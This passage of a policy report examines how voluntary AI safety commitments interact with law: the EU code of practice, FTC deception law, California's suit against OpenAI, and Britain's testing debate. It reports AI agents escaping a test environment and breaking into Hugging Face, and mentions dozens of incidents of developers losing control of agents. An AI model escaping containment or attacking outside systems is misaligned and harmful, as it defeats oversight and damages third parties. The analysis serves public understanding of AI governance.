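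Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must comply with the Act either way. A signatory can point to the code to show that it meets its duties. A company that refuses to sign has to show that its own methods are good enough, and the Commission has warned that such companies may face more requests for information. Unlike a harmonised standard, the code does not give companies that follow it a presumption of conformity, but it still saves them from designing their own proof of compliance and hoping that officials accept it.

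OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral were among the first to sign the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba were not among the early signatories. Any company that sells a covered model in the EU, including Meta, must still comply with the Act, and the Commission has been able to fine those that don't since 2 August 2026.

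Mistral signed after missing the deadline for its Seoul framework, perhaps because this promise was connected to a fine and the summit promise wasn't. However, signatories send their frameworks to the Commission and have to publish a summary only where that helps to manage the risks. Enforcement officials therefore see more than they did under the Seoul promise, while outsiders may see less.

### When a promise has to be true

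A government can also enforce a company's public promise without passing a new law. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "deceptive" business practices, and most states have similar laws. Under the FTC's long-standing test, a practice is deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choices. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

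Privacy and security promises became enforceable in this way. No law required Zoom, the video-call company, to protect meetings with end-to-end encryption, but it told users that it did. Such encryption would have kept even Zoom from seeing the meetings, and the FTC alleged that the company held keys that could give it access. In a 2020 settlement, Zoom agreed to set up a security programme and submit to outside assessments.

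How far this law reaches an AI developer depends on what the developer said. A court can check a claim like "Outside experts test every model before we release it", but "We take safety seriously" is too vague to check. A promise about the future is harder to use against a developer, because breaking it does not prove that it was false when the developer made it. The state would have to show that the developer never intended to keep the promise, or kept advertising it after abandoning the practice.

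The state may also have to show that consumers cared about the developer's promise. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals has probably never read the White House commitments. Testimony from a hospital that chose a supplier because of its published security policy would be stronger evidence.

States have brought the main cases against AI developers so far. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026 under its deceptive practices act, among other laws, and sought up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). The state's attorney general accuses the company of hiding serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). By mid-November, at least eight other states had sued over harm to ChatGPT's users. These cases mainly concern what OpenAI told the public about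 a consumer product, and no court is known to have decided whether a developer's safety commitment was deceptive.

### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models when hundreds of AI agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face got in touch.

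The state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law defines reportable incidents mostly by death, injury or catastrophic harm, but the agents had stolen data. An incident can also count if a model deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

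Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November using much older law. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two grounds:

- The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety and unfairly developed powerful models without matching safeguards.
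- Public nuisance law covers conduct that interferes with rights a community shares. Bonta argues that unsafe testing endangers anyone whose computer is connected to the internet.

*Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a summary of the complaint on the forum LessWrong, lists only nuisance, deception and unfairness as grounds. It does not list SB 53, although the state could in principle use a breach of that law to prove an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

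OpenAI's public statements are nevertheless central to the case. The complaint alleges that the company assured people it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, while ignoring signs that agents had already escaped, and that it broke its own "internal policies". The complaint's introduction does not name OpenAI's safety framework or its promises to governments. Bonta is therefore treating general assurances about safety as claims that had to be true, a broader theory than holding OpenAI to a formal commitment.

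The theory is vulnerable because the complaint accepts that OpenAI puts safeguards in the models it releases and removes them for testing. OpenAI could therefore argue that its customers got the product they were promised. A public nuisance claim avoids that problem because the victims are the owners of the systems under attack, whether or not they read anything from OpenAI.

How much OpenAI disclosed is also in dispute. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but had made only 27 public. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the company has published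 detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. Bonta says the company has stonewalled him. If the alleged figures are correct, OpenAI's voluntary reports left out most of the incidents.

The fines may be small. The Unfair Competition Law allows $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and there are two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the maximum would be

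80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which is less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total could be far larger if the court counted every misleading statement, or every customer who saw one. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than either sum, although a final ruling could take years.

Bonta had already turned one of OpenAI's voluntary practices into a binding one. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it needed his consent and signed an agreement that included security commitments. One was to keep an internal committee that reviews the safety of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. The agreement meant OpenAI could no longer freely abolish the committee, which already existed, but it did not prevent the Hugging Face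 attack.

### Britain's debate on compulsory testing

Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. Two years later, British testing still depended on developers' consent. The incidents of July 2026, at OpenAI and in UK AISI's laboratory, revived the question of whether to introduce binding rules.

The government's position is that it would legislate if the voluntary system stopped working, and that the system still works. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Sandle of Reuters in August that if regulation seemed the right mechanism, "of course, we will look at it". He defended the voluntary system, as he had in his July evidence to MPs, by pointing to the access it had secured, but he did not say what would count as failure. A month later Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI first,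 and the government is not known to have proposed a bill in response.

Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, asked in a letter of 4 September (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026) what the Hugging Face attack meant for Britain's safety arrangements, which reporting requirements applied to such incidents, and how confident ministers were in developers' own tests. She also asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether the government was considering legal requirements.

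A statute would fix one weakness in the current system, which is that developers can skip a test without penalty. It would also need to specify what developers must submit for testing. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) notes that the rule could cover only the model, or also the tools, passwords and internet access that let it act. A model that is harmless in a chat window can behave very differently when it has that access.

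Compulsory testing before release is a poor remedy for what happened in July. The OpenAI agents, which ran on unreleased models, escaped during testing, as did the agents in UK AISI's laboratory. A law that only required more tests could create more chances of escape. Rules on how to contain a model during tests and how soon a developer must report an escape would fit the incidents better. Onwurah's question about reporting requirements is closer to addressing these problems than the wider argument over whether testing should be voluntary.

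Britain's power over foreign developers is limited too. It could ban the sale of untested models in Britain, but a developer could launch elsewhere first, and a dangerous model released in California can be used against a British hospital. When the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to withhold models from UK AISI, such a ban would have made the companies choose between launching in Britain and following their own government's request.

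### Whether legal risk makes companies promise less

A company that can be sued for breaking a promise has a reason to weaken or remove it. Anthropic's recent changes look like an example. SB 53 made published frameworks enforceable in January 2026, and in February Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. GovAI notes that Anthropic also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. The goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap are explicitly not hard commitments, and putting them in a separate document keeps them out of the text that California is most likely to enforce.

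The timing fits, but Anthropic gave other reasons for the change, mainly competition and the difficulty of measuring risk. The old promise was also weaker than many people thought. GovAI points to an escape clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. Version 2 of the policy widened that clause. Deception law is supposed to encourage companies to replace a firm-sounding promise that has an exception in a footnote with a modest one they mean to keep. The public loses a commitment but gets a more accurate idea of what the company will do.

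A lawsuit from November 2026 also gives companies a reason to be less candid about danger, since a cautious lawyer would advise executives against giving warnings that plaintiffs could cite. Four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under California's Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) bases much of its case on the companies' own warnings. It cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".

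Other laws push developers toward disclosure. Companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose material risks, so silence carries legal risk too. The same complaint quotes Anthropic's November filing for its share offering, which warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish and justify each material change to their frameworks, which makes it harder to weaken a framework unnoticed. This addresses the unannounced revisions that Zhu found in developers' earlier frameworks.

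Developers have continued to make promises. OpenAI, Google and others signed the White House accord in September 2026 and a further set of principles in early December, less than three weeks after California sued. But companies may find it easy to sign general principles that no court could apply. A better test is whether new versions of their frameworks contain fewer statements that an outsider can check, but nobody is known to have measured that since SB 53 took effect.

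### Preparing for law or delaying it

The case that voluntary practice makes legislation easier is strongest in California and the EU. By 2025 a dozen companies had shown that a developer could write a safety framework and stay in business, which made it hard to argue that requiring one was unworkable. Legislators could also borrow terms and methods that the companies already used. This helps explain why SB 53 became law a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, although the expert group and SB 53's lighter duties probably mattered at least as much.

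OpenAI's lobbying is part of the evidence for delay. In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature, the company urged Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU code or had an agreement with CAISI. A voluntary testing agreement would then have replaced a state duty. California enacted SB 53 anyway, but *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the legislature weakened the bill after the industry lobbied against it.

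British ministers have similarly used voluntary access as a reason to delay a law. It is unlikely to be their only reason, since the government also wants AI investment and has kept its approach close to Washington's. Still, a minister without any access to unreleased models would have found it much harder to tell MPs in 2026 that the existing system worked.

Voluntary practice may affect what a law requires more than when it passes. SB 53 requires roughly what the leading developers already did and omits SB 1047's ban on dangerous releases. Wiener now says California should have kept the earlier version, according to Pho. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), but in August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face attack, it asked for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen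 its AI safety laws*). Three years of voluntary commitments had not led OpenAI to make that request, but by August it had good reason to look cooperative, and a stricter law would also bind its competitors.
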